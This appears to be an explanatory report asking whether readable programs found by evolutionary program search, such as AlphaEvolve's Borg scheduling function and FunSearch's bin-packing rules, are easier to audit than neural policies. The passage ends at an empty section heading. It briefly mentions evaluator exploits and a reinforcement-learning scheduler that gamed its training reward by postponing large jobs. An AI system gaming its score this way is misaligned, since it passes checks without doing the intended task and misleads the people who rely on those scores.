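# Are readable evolved programs safer to deploy than neural policies?

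## What is being compared, and why might readable code be safer?

Evolutionary program search is a method for writing software automatically. A large language model edits a program, an automatic test scores each edited version, and the high-scoring versions become the starting point for further edits. The result is source code that a human programmer might have written. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, works this way, and Google has used it to write rules that help run its data centers.

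A rule of this kind is a policy, which maps the state of a system to an action. For example, a scheduling policy picks a machine from a list for each new job. Engineers have long written such policies by hand as heuristics, which are quick decision rules that work well in practice but don't guarantee the best answer. More recently, researchers have trained neural networks to do the same work. A neural policy is stored as the trained weights of a network, while a programmatic policy is source code, a decision tree or a formula.

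Several groups that build evolved policies argue that people can read them, which makes them safer than neural networks for controlling important systems. The number of these policies in use is growing. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), a progress report on the system of the same name, describes the system as a core component of Google's infrastructure. The system has produced new rules for what a cache should discard, and heuristics for the database Spanner that cut the ratio of data written to data requested by 20%.

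### From seed program to shipped code

A search needs a problem statement in plain language, a seed program and an evaluator, which is an automatic test or simulator that scores each candidate. The user typically supplies the evaluator, according to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025). Setting this up can be the slow part. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people working with AlphaEvolve, describes experts who spent many months finding the hidden constraints and the scoring that would steer the search toward valid solutions.

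The seed has to run, but it doesn't have to perform well. According to the *AlphaEvolve* technical paper (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), it can consist of one-line functions that return a constant. The user marks the parts of the code that the search may change, and the rest stays the same.

In each turn of the loop, AlphaEvolve draws from a database of earlier programs. It takes one program as the parent and some other good ones as inspiration, and puts them into a prompt along with their scores. The prompt goes to the proposer, the language model that writes the candidate programs. In the 2025 version, two of Google's Gemini models shared this job, a fast one to produce many candidates and a stronger one to produce the occasional better idea. The proposer usually replies with a list of edits, each giving a passage to find and the text to replace it with. Applying the edits to the parent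 gives a new program, the child.

The evaluator then runs the child and returns one or more numbers, where higher is better. It can try small or easy cases first and drop a candidate that fails them, which matters when a full evaluation takes on the order of 100 hours of computing. Selection uses these numbers, so it does not reward qualities that the evaluator does not measure, such as readability. AlphaEvolve lets users add a grade for simplicity, which a separate language model awards, but this is optional. A gap in the evaluator also allows for an evaluator exploit, a program that earns a high score without doing the intended task.

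The child and its scores go back into the database, and the loop repeats. The database has to favor strong programs while keeping enough unusual ones that the search does not converge on the first decent solution. When Novikov and colleagues stopped building on earlier programs and gave the proposer the same seed program every time, results fell on both mathematical tasks they tried.

A search can take little money and computing time. *Man-Made Heuristics Are Dead. Long Live Code Generators!* (Dwivedula, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) describes PolicySmith, a smaller system from the University of Texas at Austin that evolved rules for what a web cache should throw out when it is full. Its proposer wrote 25 candidates in each of 20 rounds, 500 in all, using the two best so far as examples each time. Scoring the 500 took 5.5 hours of processor time, and eight searches together cost about $7 in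 language-model fees.

At the end, the user deploys the best program. The language model plays no part when the code runs, and an engineer can put the program through the same review and release process as any other software change.

### The Borg heuristic

Borg assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centers. According to *Large-scale cluster management at Google with Borg* (Verma, Pedrosa and colleagues, 2015), it manages machines in groups with a median size of about 10,000 and places a job in two steps. A feasibility check finds the machines that meet the job's constraints and have enough room. A scoring step then picks one of them.

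Scoring is hard because a machine can run out of one resource while it still has plenty of another. If every processor core is busy, the machine's free memory is useless, and Google calls it "stranded". Spreading jobs thinly leaves headroom for sudden load but breaks the free space into pieces too small for large jobs. Packing machines tightly avoids that, but jobs suffer if someone has underestimated what they need. In 2015 Google used a compromise that packed its workloads 3–5% more efficiently than tight packing did. Google DeepMind (2023) still described Borg's scheduling rules as manually coded in June of that year.

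An early version of AlphaEvolve took the scoring function then in production as its seed and evolved a replacement, which Novikov and colleagues print in full. It takes up seven lines. Let *c* be the share of a machine's free processor capacity that the job would use, and *m* the share of its free memory. Then:

score = −(*c* + *m* + *m*/*c* + *c*/*m*)

Borg prefers the machine with the highest score, subject to its other objectives. Take a job that needs 2 cores and 8 GB of memory, and two machines that could run it. (The job and the machines are invented for illustration.)

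| | Machine A | Machine B |
|---|---|---|
| Free before the job | 8 cores, 32 GB | 4 cores, 64 GB |
| *c* | 2/8 = 0.25 | 2/4 = 0.5 |
| *m* | 8/32 = 0.25 | 8/64 = 0.125 |
| *m*/*c* + *c*/*m* | 1 + 1 = 2 | 0.25 + 4 = 4.25 |
| Score | −2.5 | −4.875 |
| Free after the job | 6 cores, 24 GB | 2 cores, 56 GB |

The job goes to machine A, where the ratio of free cores to free memory stays the same. On machine B it would have left 56 GB of memory free but only two cores. The fractions *m*/*c* and *c*/*m* account for most of the gap between the two scores. Their sum is smallest when the job takes equal shares of both resources, and it grows quickly as the shares diverge. The terms *c* and *m* add a preference for emptier machines. The job would exactly fill a third machine with 2 cores and 8 GB free, but that machine would score only −4.

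During the search, the evaluator was a simulator built on historical snapshots of Google's workloads. Novikov and colleagues then tested the best function on recent workloads that the search had not used, to guard against overfitting, where a program performs well on the cases used in the search but not on new ones. It beat the function in production, and Google rolled it out to its entire fleet. Measurements after the rollout agreed with the simulator and showed that the function recovers, on average, 0.7% of Google's computing resources, which would otherwise be stranded.

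It also ranks only machines that Borg has already found able to run the job, which is why Novikov and colleagues call the resulting decisions "effectively correct by construction." A bad ranking could waste capacity, but it could not send a job to a machine that cannot run it. The surrounding system provides that protection and would do the same for a neural network in the same role.

### How reinforcement learning produces a neural policy

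Google chose not to use the alternative, deep reinforcement learning, for this job. In reinforcement learning, a policy picks an action in the current state, the environment returns a reward and a new state, and the goal of training is to find the policy with the highest total reward over time (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*). Later rewards usually count for a little less than immediate ones. "Deep" means that a neural network represents the policy.

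*Learning Scheduling Algorithms for Data Processing Clusters* (Mao, Schwarzkopf and colleagues, 2018) describes Decima, a neural policy trained to schedule work in Spark, a system that splits large data-processing jobs into stages and runs them across many machines. For every stage of every waiting job, the network receives a few numbers, such as how many tasks remain and how long they take on average. It then chooses which stage to run next and sets a limit on how many worker processes that job may occupy.

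The weights start out random and the first decisions are poor. Training takes place in a simulator, which charges a penalty after each action, equal to the time since the previous action multiplied by the number of jobs in the system. Three seconds with ten jobs in the system therefore cost 30 points. After each run the training algorithm adjusts the weights by the rule

θ ← θ + α Σₖ ∇log π(sₖ, aₖ) · (Rₖ − bₖ)

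where θ stands for all the weights, α for the step size, and π(sₖ, aₖ) for the probability that the policy takes action aₖ in state sₖ. Rₖ is the total reward from step *k* onward and bₖ is the average total at that point. If an action led to a better result than average, the adjustment makes it more likely next time, and if it led to a worse one, less likely. Over a large number of simulated runs these small adjustments add up to a scheduling policy.

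Decima, a small neural network, cut average job completion time by at least 21% compared with hand-tuned heuristics on a 25-machine cluster. It has 12,736 weights in a 50-kilobyte file and makes each decision in under 15 milliseconds. Its designers chose the inputs, the network's layout and the penalty, but training set the weights. An engineer who opens the file finds 12,736 numbers, whereas the Borg function is two ratios and a sum.

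The two methods are more alike than the programs and policies they produce. Both optimize a score, usually in a simulator, and both can go wrong when the score or the simulator is flawed. Mao and colleagues had to end their training runs at random times, because with a fixed end time the policy could score well by postponing large jobs until the run ended.

Distillation is a middle route, in which a simpler policy is trained to imitate a neural one. In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) trained a network to drive a simulated racing car, then searched for a short program that behaved as much like the network as possible. So a readable policy need not come from evolutionary search.

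### What DeepMind and others claim for code

Novikov and colleagues say they chose evolved code over deep reinforcement learning because it performed better and had clear advantages in "interpretability, debuggability, predictability, and ease of deployment," which they call essential for a mission-critical system. Google DeepMind's public announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), attributes the same four advantages to "human-readable code" and adds that the Borg function had by then been in production for over a year.

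Neither text defines interpretability, debuggability, predictability or ease of deployment. In ordinary engineering use, interpretability means that people can tell why the function ranks one machine above another, debuggability that they can trace a bad decision to the line that caused it, and predictability that they can tell in advance how it will handle a new job. The function is easy to deploy because a few lines of arithmetic need no special hardware or separate service. The paper gives no figures for the reinforcement-learning alternative and does not measure any of the four advantages, so its claim on this point is an engineering judgment. That judgment deserves some weight because it comes from people who had to keep a very large system running.

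In 2018, years before AlphaEvolve, Verma, Murali and their co-authors argued that programmatic policies are easier to interpret than neural networks and open to mathematical verification. A similar claim about interpretable programs accompanied FunSearch, DeepMind's forerunner of AlphaEvolve. Dwivedula and colleagues go furthest, calling policy code "safer and more interpretable" than opaque learned models. They list opaque behavior, complicated training and deployment, slower decisions and safety concerns as drawbacks of neural policies. These sources are not fully independent, because Swarat Chaudhuri is an author of the 2018 paper, the AlphaEvolve paper and the PolicySmith paper, and Pushmeet Kohli is an author of the first two.

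### What an auditor does with a policy

Someone deciding whether to approve a policy can do four things with it, and its form may matter more for some of these than for others.

Inspecting a policy means reading it to work out what it will do. A reader of the Borg function can see at once that the score depends only on processor and memory figures, so the job owner's name, for example, cannot affect it.

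Testing means running the policy on chosen cases and checking the results, as Google did with its unseen workloads. The tester does not need to understand the policy or even look at it.

Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a policy has a stated property for every input in a stated range, including inputs that no one has tried. The Borg function provides a very small example. The square of *c* − *m* is never negative, so *m*/*c* + *c*/*m* is never less than 2. Every job that needs some of both resources therefore scores below −2 on any machine.

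Maintenance continues after release. Workloads and hardware change, people discover faults, and someone has to find the cause of each problem, fix it and make sure the fix has not broken anything else.

Readability, interpretability and auditability are different properties, though writers on this subject often treat them as the same. Readability is how easily a person can follow what each line of a program does. Interpretability is how well a person can predict what a policy will do and explain why it works. Auditability is how well someone other than the maker can inspect, test and verify a policy and trace its faults.

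Kohler and colleagues point out that researchers have no agreed definition or measure of interpretability for policies, so any claim about it depends on the definition used. They find more agreement on simulatability, which is how easily a person can work out by hand the action a policy takes in a given state. This can refer to the effort of working out a single action or of reading the whole policy. In a large decision tree, a single action is easy to trace because each decision follows one short path from the root to a leaf, but reading every branch could take days. The Borg function is easy to simulate in both senses, which makes it a favorable example of evolved code and possibly an untypical one.

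### The argument, step by step

None of these groups lays out the case for code as a formal argument. Put together from what they do write, it runs as follows:

1. Evolutionary program search produces policies that are short and readable.
2. People who read such a policy come to understand it.
3. People who understand a policy can find its faults, before release or soon after.
4. Neural policies do not allow this, because no one can read a network's weights in the same way.
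5. Therefore evolved code is safer to deploy than a neural policy that does the same job.

Each of the first three premises leads to the next, so the argument needs all of them. The second fails if people can read each line of the code but can't understand the whole, and the third fails if they understand the code but still miss its faults. The fourth premise is needed to compare readable code with neural policies. If engineers had some other way to find a neural policy's faults, even perfectly readable code could have no advantage.

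The argument that readable code is safer depends on a person reading it, so it applies mostly to inspection and maintenance. Code might also be easier to test or to prove properties of, which would be a reason to prefer it even if nobody read it.

In this report, "safer" means that the policy has fewer undetected faults when it goes into service and that faults found later can be repaired more quickly. It does not cover how much damage a fault can do, which depends largely on what the policy controls and what checks surround it.

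## Does being able to read evolved code mean understanding it?

The claim that evolved programs are interpretable goes back to FunSearch, AlphaEvolve's forerunner. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain et al., 2023) reported that FunSearch's programs "tend to be interpretable," meaning that people find them easier to read and understand than a list of numbers. That comparison is useful in mathematics, where a computer search often returns only such a list. One of FunSearch's results is a set of more than 200,000 vectors, and the program that generates it is only a few lines long. A policy has to meet a higher standard, because the person who approves it has to know what it will do with inputs that nobody has seen yet. A program can be far easier to read than 200,000 vectors and still leave that person unable to predict its behavior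 on those inputs.

FunSearch also produced policies for the online bin packing problem. Herrmann and Pallez (2025) went through the best of them line by line in *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem*. They concluded that the rules are readable but largely opaque, even to experts in the field.

### Packing items into bins

In online bin packing, each item must go into a bin before the next one arrives. Items vary in size, and the aim is to use as few equal-capacity bins as possible. Borg's scheduling problem is a harder version, with two resources instead of one.

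All the rules discussed here are priority functions. A priority function scores every bin that has room for the new item, and the item goes into the bin with the highest score. An empty bin is always among the candidates.

Three simple bin-packing rules are decades old. FirstFit puts the item into the oldest bin with enough room. BestFit picks the fullest bin that still has room, and WorstFit picks the emptiest bin already in use. All three open a new bin only when no used bin has room. BestFit often leaves a gap too small for any later item.

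### c12: 25 lines and two thresholds

FunSearch evolved the rule c12 for bins with a capacity of 150 and items of size 20 to 100, where every whole-number size is equally likely. The code has 25 lines. Almost all of them test one quantity, the space that would remain in a bin after the item went in:

| Space left after the item | Score |
|---|---|
| 0–2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 |
| 4–5 | 2 |
| 6–7 | 1 |
| 8–9 | 0.9 |
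| 10–12 | 0.95 |
| 13–15 | 0.97 |
| 16–21 | 0.98 |
| 22 or more | 0.99 |

Suppose an item of size 40 arrives when two used bins have 55 and 80 units free.

| | Bin 1 | Bin 2 | Empty bin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free before the item | 55 | 80 | 150 |
| Free after the item | 15 | 40 | 110 |
| c12's score | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

BestFit puts the item into bin 1 and leaves 15 units there. No item is smaller than 20, so those 15 units can never be filled. Under c12, bin 1 has the lowest score and the other two bins tie. Ties go to the earlier bin, so the item goes into bin 2. That leaves 40 units in bin 2, enough for at least one more small item, and bin 1 keeps its 55 units for an item that fits better.

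The fine grades that c12 gives to gaps of 8 to 21 units in the first table have no effect. The largest item has size 100, so an empty bin always keeps at least 50 units and scores 0.99, and a bin that scores between 0.9 and 0.98 is never chosen over it. Herrmann and Pallez point out that an engineer could delete 10 of the 25 lines. Gaps of 8 to 20 units would then fall through to the next test and score 0.98, which is still too low to be chosen. A reader can't tell from the function alone that these lines are dead, because that depends on the surrounding program always having an empty bin available.

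That leaves two thresholds. If some bin would have 7 units or fewer left, c12 uses one of the tightest fits. Otherwise it uses the first bin that would have at least 22 left. Herrmann and Pallez also tried a smoothed version that uses BestFit below the lower threshold and FirstFit above the upper one. It performed about as well.

A reader can also work out why c12 works. No item fits in a gap of less than 20 units, so a bin with a gap that small is closed. c12 closes a bin only when the waste is small, and otherwise leaves enough space for another item. Over 1,000 random sequences of 500 items, it used 2.0% fewer bins than BestFit on average. With fewer than 90 items, BestFit did better, presumably because c12 had left space for items that never came.

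Romera-Paredes and colleagues had already described the strategy in outline, noting that several of FunSearch's rules fill the fullest bin only when the fit is very tight. So c12 supports the case for readable code, but its upper threshold makes sense only to someone who knows how small the items can be.

### c14: a threshold that is not in the code

FunSearch evolved c14 for bins with a capacity of 100 and items whose sizes follow a Weibull distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped here. Romera-Paredes and colleagues chose this distribution because it resembles many real scheduling problems. Most sizes are fairly close to 40, and only about 8% of items are smaller than 20.

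On sequences of 100,000 of these items, FunSearch used 0.03% more bins than a theoretical minimum, while BestFit used 3.79% more. c14 is also much shorter than c12, at seven lines in the version printed in *Beyond the Hype* (Sim, Renau and Hart, 2025). In that benchmarking study, c14 transferred poorly to other kinds of items.

Let *s* be the size of the item, *r* the free space in a bin and *C* the capacity. The code first computes

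f(*s*, *r*) = (*r* − *C*)²/*s* + *r*²/*s*² + *r*²/*s*³

which is high for a nearly full bin and low for a nearly empty one. It then reverses the sign for every bin that the item would not fill exactly. Up to this point a reader can still say what the rule does: it uses an exact fit if there is one and otherwise opens a new bin. But one more line follows, which subtracts from each bin's score the score of the bin before it in the list.

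The effect of that line shows up in a small example, invented for illustration, with an item of size 30 and three bins.

| Free space, in list order | f | After the sign change | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 121.84 | −121.84 | −121.84 |
| 60 | 57.47 | −57.47 | 64.37 |
| 100 (empty) | 11.48 | −11.48 | 45.99 |

The item goes into the bin with 60 units free. If the first two bins swap places, the final scores become −57.47 for the bin with 60 units free, −64.37 for the bin with 40, and 110.36 for the empty one, so the item goes into a new bin. Only the order of the bins in the list has changed. FirstFit also depends on the order of the bins, but anyone can state how in one sentence.

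Herrmann and Pallez could not understand this line from the code alone, so they turned to experiments. They ran c14 on a sequence of 50,000 items and compared each choice with WorstFit's. When neither rule opened a new bin, the two mostly picked the same bin. But c14 often opened a new bin when a used one still had room. In those cases, Herrmann and Pallez looked at how much space would have remained in the bin WorstFit would have picked, and they found a cut-off at about 20 or 21 units.

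In their working summary, c14 uses an exact fit if one exists. If none does, it acts like WorstFit when more than about 20 units would remain, and otherwise it opens a new bin. c14's actual behavior still differs noticeably from this summary.

The threshold of 21 is written in c12's code but appears nowhere in c14's. In c14 it arises from the formula, the subtraction and the row of bins left by earlier choices, so it becomes visible only when the rule runs. Herrmann and Pallez report that finding it took scheduling expertise, multiple attempts and several rounds of experiments, which they considered no different from the work a black box would have required.

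They also examined a rule from Evolution of Heuristics (EoH), a later system that evolves a plain-language description of each rule along with its code. Its score for a bin is

*r* / ((e^(*r*−*s*) + 0.7) · e^(*r*−*s*)) + (1 − (*r*−*s*)/*r*) · √(*r*−*s*), plus 0.5 if *r* > 4*s*

The order of the bins no longer matters here. The second term equals *s*√(*r*−*s*)/*r*, which is largest when *r* is 2*s*. Before the extra 0.5 is added, and apart from near-exact fits, the formula therefore favors a bin with room for a second item of the same size. Herrmann and Pallez still found the rule hard to explain, especially the extra 0.5. A comment in the code wrongly describes this adjustment as a penalty for large bins. The rule picks the bin with the highest score, so adding 0.5 makes it more likely to choose them.

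### A simpler rule that does slightly better

All three rules seem to exploit the same two facts, that many items are still to come and that few of them are very small. Herrmann and Pallez turned this into a family of rules with two thresholds, *a* and *b*:

1. If some bin would have at most *a* units left, use the tightest fit.
2. Otherwise, consider the bins that would have at least *b* units left, and choose among them by FirstFit, BestFit or WorstFit.
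3. If there are none, open a new bin.

They then looked for the best thresholds for each kind of item. The percentages below are average savings in the number of bins.

| Items | Second step | *a*, *b* | Saving over the evolved rules | Saving over BestFit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sizes 20–100, bins of 150 | FirstFit | 5, 24 | 0.71% over c12 | 2.71% |
| Weibull sizes, bins of 100 | WorstFit | 1, 21 | 0.12% over c14, 0.15% over EoH | 3.39% |

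The simpler rule performs at least as well as c14, which matters more than its tiny advantage. Several other pairs of thresholds did nearly as well, so the result doesn't depend on exact tuning. All the experiments, including tuning, took a few minutes on a laptop, whereas FunSearch used on the order of a million samples from its language model.

The simple rule's weak spot is also easy to find. If every item were smaller than *b*, the rule could stop filling each bin while nearly *b* units were still free. Herrmann and Pallez show that it might then use up to *C*/(*C* − *b*) times the minimum number of bins. That is up to about 19% more than the minimum with the first pair of thresholds and 27% more with the second. An operator who expects many tiny items can therefore foresee the problem.

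Herrmann and Pallez concede that knowing something better than BestFit existed may have helped them. The same kind of hint helps AlphaEvolve. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* describes a search for small sets of points with a certain geometric property, in which the system's first results were much worse than the best known. After its users told it what size was possible, it found several constructions of that size.

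For c12, though, the concession may be too small. The code contains the thresholds 7 and 21, and Herrmann and Pallez propose a rule of the same form for the same items, with 5 and 24. The evolved program showed them that an answer existed and also gave them a good part of it.

A team can work out the idea behind the program that a search returns, then deploy a simple handwritten rule instead of the program itself. For bin packing, this would not have reduced performance.

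### How much understanding does an auditor need?

Herrmann and Pallez take their definition of interpretability from a 2016 paper by Been Kim and two co-authors, who call a method interpretable if a user can "correctly and efficiently predict the method's results." For a packing rule, "results" could mean the bin it picks next or the number of bins it uses in the long run. Herrmann and Pallez use the long-run meaning and ask whether someone who looked at the code could have predicted that the rule would do better than BestFit. They answer no for both c14 and the EoH rule.

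Few rules would pass this test. It is easy to explain why the Borg function favors one machine over another, but nobody could have learned from the formula how much computing capacity it would recover, so Google had to measure that. Even FirstFit and BestFit, which each take one sentence to describe, were the subject of a 1984 paper that worked out how much space they waste on evenly distributed items.

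An auditor might require only that people can trace a single decision after the fact. All three evolved rules meet this requirement, since anyone with the item's size and the list of bins can redo the arithmetic. Tracing helps explain a fault that has already happened. Researchers have measured how much effort it takes for different kinds of policy.

An auditor might also want to know what information can influence a decision. Reading c14 helps with this, even if the auditor never works out what the rule does overall. The last line shows that a bin's score depends on its neighbor in the list, so a careful reviewer could immediately object to that or ask for tests with the bins in a different order.

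Approving a policy before release also requires a statement of what it will and will not do in cases that have not come up yet. Such a statement is easy to extract from c12, which never leaves a gap of 8 to 21 units on the items it was built for. Nobody has extracted a comparable statement from c14, and the best available summary is an approximation from experiments. By this standard, which seems right for a policy about to go into service, c12 is interpretable and c14 is not, although both are short and readable.

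Readable rules that are hard to understand predate language models. In 2017, two researchers used simulation and machine learning to derive a formula for ordering jobs on a parallel computer. The formula multiplies the logarithm of a job's release time by the number of nodes, then adds 870 times the logarithm of the job's size. Herrmann and Pallez cite it as another rule that people can read and get some feeling for, but not easily understand.

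Their evidence is limited to two experts' account of three rules for one problem. They did not run a controlled study with many readers, and they set out to challenge FunSearch's claim to mathematical discovery. They report that 744 papers had cited the FunSearch paper by October 2025, that 91 of these mention bin packing, and that they found none that built on the ideas in these rules. This is weak support, because many of those papers were about better search methods. The finding about c14 is stronger, since anyone with a calculator can reproduce the effect of changing the order of the bins.

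### Where reading did expose structure

The best example in favor of readable code comes from the FunSearch paper and concerns cap sets. A cap set is a collection of points in an *n*-dimensional grid, with three positions along each dimension, in which no three points lie on a line. Lines may wrap around the edges of the grid. The size of the largest cap set grows roughly like a constant raised to the power *n*, and mathematicians want to know that constant.

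One way to raise the lower bound is to construct an admissible set, which describes how to combine small cap sets into large ones. FunSearch evolved a program that builds an admissible set in 12 dimensions, which raised the bound from 2.2180 to 2.2184. Romera-Paredes and colleagues read the program and noticed that it treated the 12 coordinates as four groups of three. They checked the set and found that rotating the coordinates within any group left it unchanged.

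They then restricted FunSearch to sets with this symmetry. This made the search space much smaller and allowed FunSearch to work in higher dimensions, where a set in 24 dimensions raised the bound to 2.2202. The improvement that began with reading the code was more than four times as large as the original one. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) quotes Jordan Ellenberg, a mathematician on the project, as calling FunSearch's solutions "far conceptually richer than a mere list of numbers."

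Ellenberg later had a similar experience with AlphaEvolve. In *Bruhat intervals that are large hypercubes*, Ellenberg, Libedinsky and colleagues (2026) looked for pairs of permutations, or reorderings of *n* objects, with a high value of a quantity called the d-invariant. Their own best construction gave about 2*n*. An overnight run of AlphaEvolve returned a rather long program that did better, but much of its code did nothing useful. It contained an optimization routine that almost never ran and a search through many constructions that always ended with the same one.

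The mathematicians found the small part of the code that produced the construction. When *n* is a power of two, it is equivalent to writing each position in binary and reversing the digits. With eight objects, for example, position 1 (001 in binary) goes to position 4 (100). Within a few days they could explain why this worked and prove that the pattern continues for larger powers of two. For 1,024 objects, the new construction gives 5,120, compared with 2,044 for the old one.

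Even bin packing has produced a success. In *The Art of Being Difficult*, Nikoleit, Anand and colleagues (2026) used FunSearch to find lists of items that BestFit handles badly when they arrive in random order. The best program produced a list of 14 items, 12 of which came in two sizes. On this list, BestFit used almost 1.5 times as many bins as necessary. An ordinary numerical search found a list that was nearly as difficult, with a ratio of 1.478, but the 13 sizes in that list showed no pattern.

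The repeated sizes gave the researchers an idea for a proof. Six items of size 7 and seven items of size 6 exactly fill two bins of capacity 42 if each size has its own bin. But a bin that holds both sizes can never be exactly full, so once the sizes mix, the items need a third bin. With larger numbers on the same pattern, a random order makes mixing almost certain. This proves that BestFit can need 1.5 times the minimum number of bins, where the best bound before had been 1.3. The two lists had nearly equal scores, but people could build only on the one that came from a program.

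These cases show that people can learn a great deal from evolved code, but those people could choose which programs to study. Nikoleit and colleagues say they could interpret the structure of some of their programs, while others relied on fixed numbers and offered little insight. Ellenberg and colleagues say that small improvements on known results are typically hard to interpret.

Their example is another FunSearch discovery, a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions. Reading the program that builds it let the FunSearch team write the set in a simpler form. More than two years later, Ellenberg and colleagues still had no satisfying explanation of why the set is so large, and they think there may not be one. An auditor has to judge such a program if someone wants to deploy it, and can't move on to another as a mathematician can.

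In the successful cases, people usually understood a simplified version that they had written themselves. That is fine in mathematics, where the simplified version can replace the original. But a company that understands the simplified rule and deploys the evolved one has to show that the two behave alike. They behave nearly alike for c12 but not for c14.

### What mathematicians do with AlphaEvolve's programs

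AlphaEvolve's programs can be much longer than FunSearch's, and how well people understand them depends partly on the goal of the search. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* describes two ways of using the system. In search mode, each program searches for one good answer within a time limit, and the final result often comes from a chain of specialized programs that each improve on the last. The mathematicians found these programs hard to interpret, although they could still study the answer. In generalizer mode, the program has to solve the problem at every size, and some of these programs revealed a general idea.

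To get interpretable programs that worked across many sizes, the mathematicians showed AlphaEvolve its earlier solutions only for small cases, and found that less data encouraged more fundamental ideas. When Nikoleit and colleagues started FunSearch from a fixed list of numbers, it mostly produced other fixed lists and did not add loops or formulas. Both observations suggest that people can make evolved code easier to understand by changing how they set up the search.

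Generalizer mode doesn't guarantee an answer that is easy to understand, however. In one problem about sets of points, AlphaEvolve built its answer from complicated curved surfaces, which Deep Think, another Google AI system, had trouble analyzing. The mathematicians replaced these by hand with simpler surfaces, added some ideas from probability, and got a better result than AlphaEvolve's.

Most users do not study the code. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, 11 mathematicians ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments over three months. Because reading a program of over 1,000 lines was an inefficient way to tell whether an experiment was making progress, they looked at charts of the scores, the mathematical objects the programs produced and pictures of those objects. Short AI-written summaries helped them decide which programs to examine more closely. One participant could not tell whether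 a result was "just a lucky configuration or an interesting new strategy."

Some of the participants rarely write code, which may partly explain this. They also had a good reason to look at the output first, because a mathematical construction is a finished object, and a computer can often check directly whether it meets the conditions, whatever the program that produced it looks like. A scheduling policy instead produces a stream of decisions, most of which have not yet been made when someone has to approve the policy.

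## How long and tangled do evolved programs get?

Evolved programs vary widely in length, although the case for them assumes they are short and readable. The Borg function and c14 are seven lines each and c12 is 25, but one evolved compiler heuristic is 143 lines, and some of AlphaEvolve's mathematical programs are longer than 1,000. Nothing in the basic search loop keeps code short unless the evaluator measures length.

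### Bloat in older genetic programming

In classical genetic programming, a program is a tree of simple operations, and the search makes new programs by swapping random branches between two parent programs. The trees tend to fill up with code that doesn't improve the score. Researchers knew about this problem, called bloat, long before language models.

Langdon and Poli (1997), in *Fitness Causes Bloat*, evolved programs that steer an artificial ant along a trail. They compared runs with and without selection on the score and showed that selection makes the programs grow. Their explanation is that there are many more long ways to write a given solution than short ones, so once the search stops finding better programs, it mostly finds equally good ones, and most of those are long.

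Twenty years later, *Long-Term Evolution of Genetic Programming Populations* (Langdon, 2017) reported runs of thousands of generations on a logic problem with only 64 possible inputs. In one run, all 500 programs had a perfect score by generation 312, yet the trees kept growing until one hit the limit of a million nodes, about 5,000 generations later. On average, only 497 instructions in a tree had any effect on its output. The code that had no effect protected the rest, because a random swap was more likely to land in it and leave the working part intact.

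A language model doesn't swap random branches, and it learned from code that people wrote, so million-node programs are unlikely. But the counting argument applies to any search that scores only what a program does. For example, c12 has ten lines that an engineer could delete, and they didn't lower its score in the search.

### Growth over 121 runs

*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on how programs change during a search. Its dataset, EvoTrace, covers 121 runs of 100 steps each, using four search frameworks (OpenEvolve, GEPA, EvoX and ShinkaEvolve), five language models and 16 tasks. Six tasks were mathematical problems in Python, such as packing circles, and ten were C++ problems from programming contests. The dataset includes the full source of all 10,672 programs, along with their scores, their parents and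 the prompts that produced them.

| Median change from the seed to the best program | Length in lines | Numeric constants |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical tasks | 1.33 times | 1.70 times |
| Contest tasks | about level | about level |

This growth is modest, far less than in classical bloat. But the figures are ratios, so they depend on the seed. The contest programs stayed level partly because their seeds were already large, and a reviewer would have to read all of that code even if the search had added nothing. On the mathematical tasks, the number of constants grew faster than the number of lines.

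Pelleriti and colleagues also found that few edits separated the seed program from the best one, with a median of six on the mathematical tasks and four on the contest tasks. Most of each run went into branches that did not lead to the best program. A reviewer with the search records could therefore read just those few edits, which may be easier than reading a long program without its history.

In the median run, about 30% of the lines that the language model added restored lines deleted earlier in the same line of descent, typically about five steps before. This share rose over time in 118 of the 121 runs. According to the paper's appendix, the 30% includes lines that differ from the deleted ones only in their numbers, as well as changes to comments or spacing, so the share of exact restorations is lower. The main text, however, describes the restored lines as identical to the deleted ones.

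For example, in one run on a geometry problem, the program used simulated annealing, a search method that accepts bad moves freely at first and more rarely as a "temperature" falls. One line set the cooling rate to 0.99992. An edit changed it to 0.99988, a later one restored 0.99992, and further edits removed the line and added it back. If the program multiplies the temperature by this number at every step, the small change from 0.99992 to 0.99988 makes the temperature halve about every 5,800 steps instead of every 8,700. A reader can work that out and still not know which value is right.

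### How much of the gain is tuning?

Changes to constants were the most common type of edit in EvoTrace. To find out how much they contributed, Pelleriti and colleagues took 36 programs from the middle of runs and adjusted only their constants, in three steps:

1. A language model read the program and picked up to eight constants worth tuning, with a range for each. It left out numbers that define the problem, such as how many circles to pack.
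2. A script moved the chosen constants into one block at the top of the program. The median program had six.
3. An optimizer tried 24 settings. The first eight were random, and it chose the other 16 by learning from the results so far.

Tuning improved 22 of the 36 programs. For 15 of those 22, the paper also compares the tuned program with the best one the full run found, and the tuned program matched or beat it in 13 cases. The largest gain came in another run on the geometry problem from the cooling-rate example. The full run's best score was 0.521, and one of its earlier programs scored 0.886 after tuning.

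The test covers few programs, reports results only for mathematical tasks, and compares tuned programs with final programs that nobody had tuned in the same way, though tuning might have improved those too. Even so, on these tasks much of what the search achieved late in a run was equivalent to tuning a few parameters.

This result means that an auditor may find constants in an evolved program that are there only because they scored well. The auditor can see where the code uses a constant but not why it has that value. The extra 0.5 in the EoH rule is one such unexplained constant. If a value suits only the cases in the evaluator, the program may do worse when conditions change, and the auditor won't be able to tell this from reading the code.

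An auditor can still learn a lot about an unexplained constant by changing it and rerunning the evaluator. If the score hardly moves over a wide range, the exact value matters little, as with the thresholds in Herrmann and Pallez's simple packing rule. If a small change makes the score drop sharply, the constant needs an explanation or at least a test on fresh cases. The tuning test needed only 24 evaluations per program, so this kind of check is practical wherever the evaluator takes little compute.

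### Does the score reward complexity?

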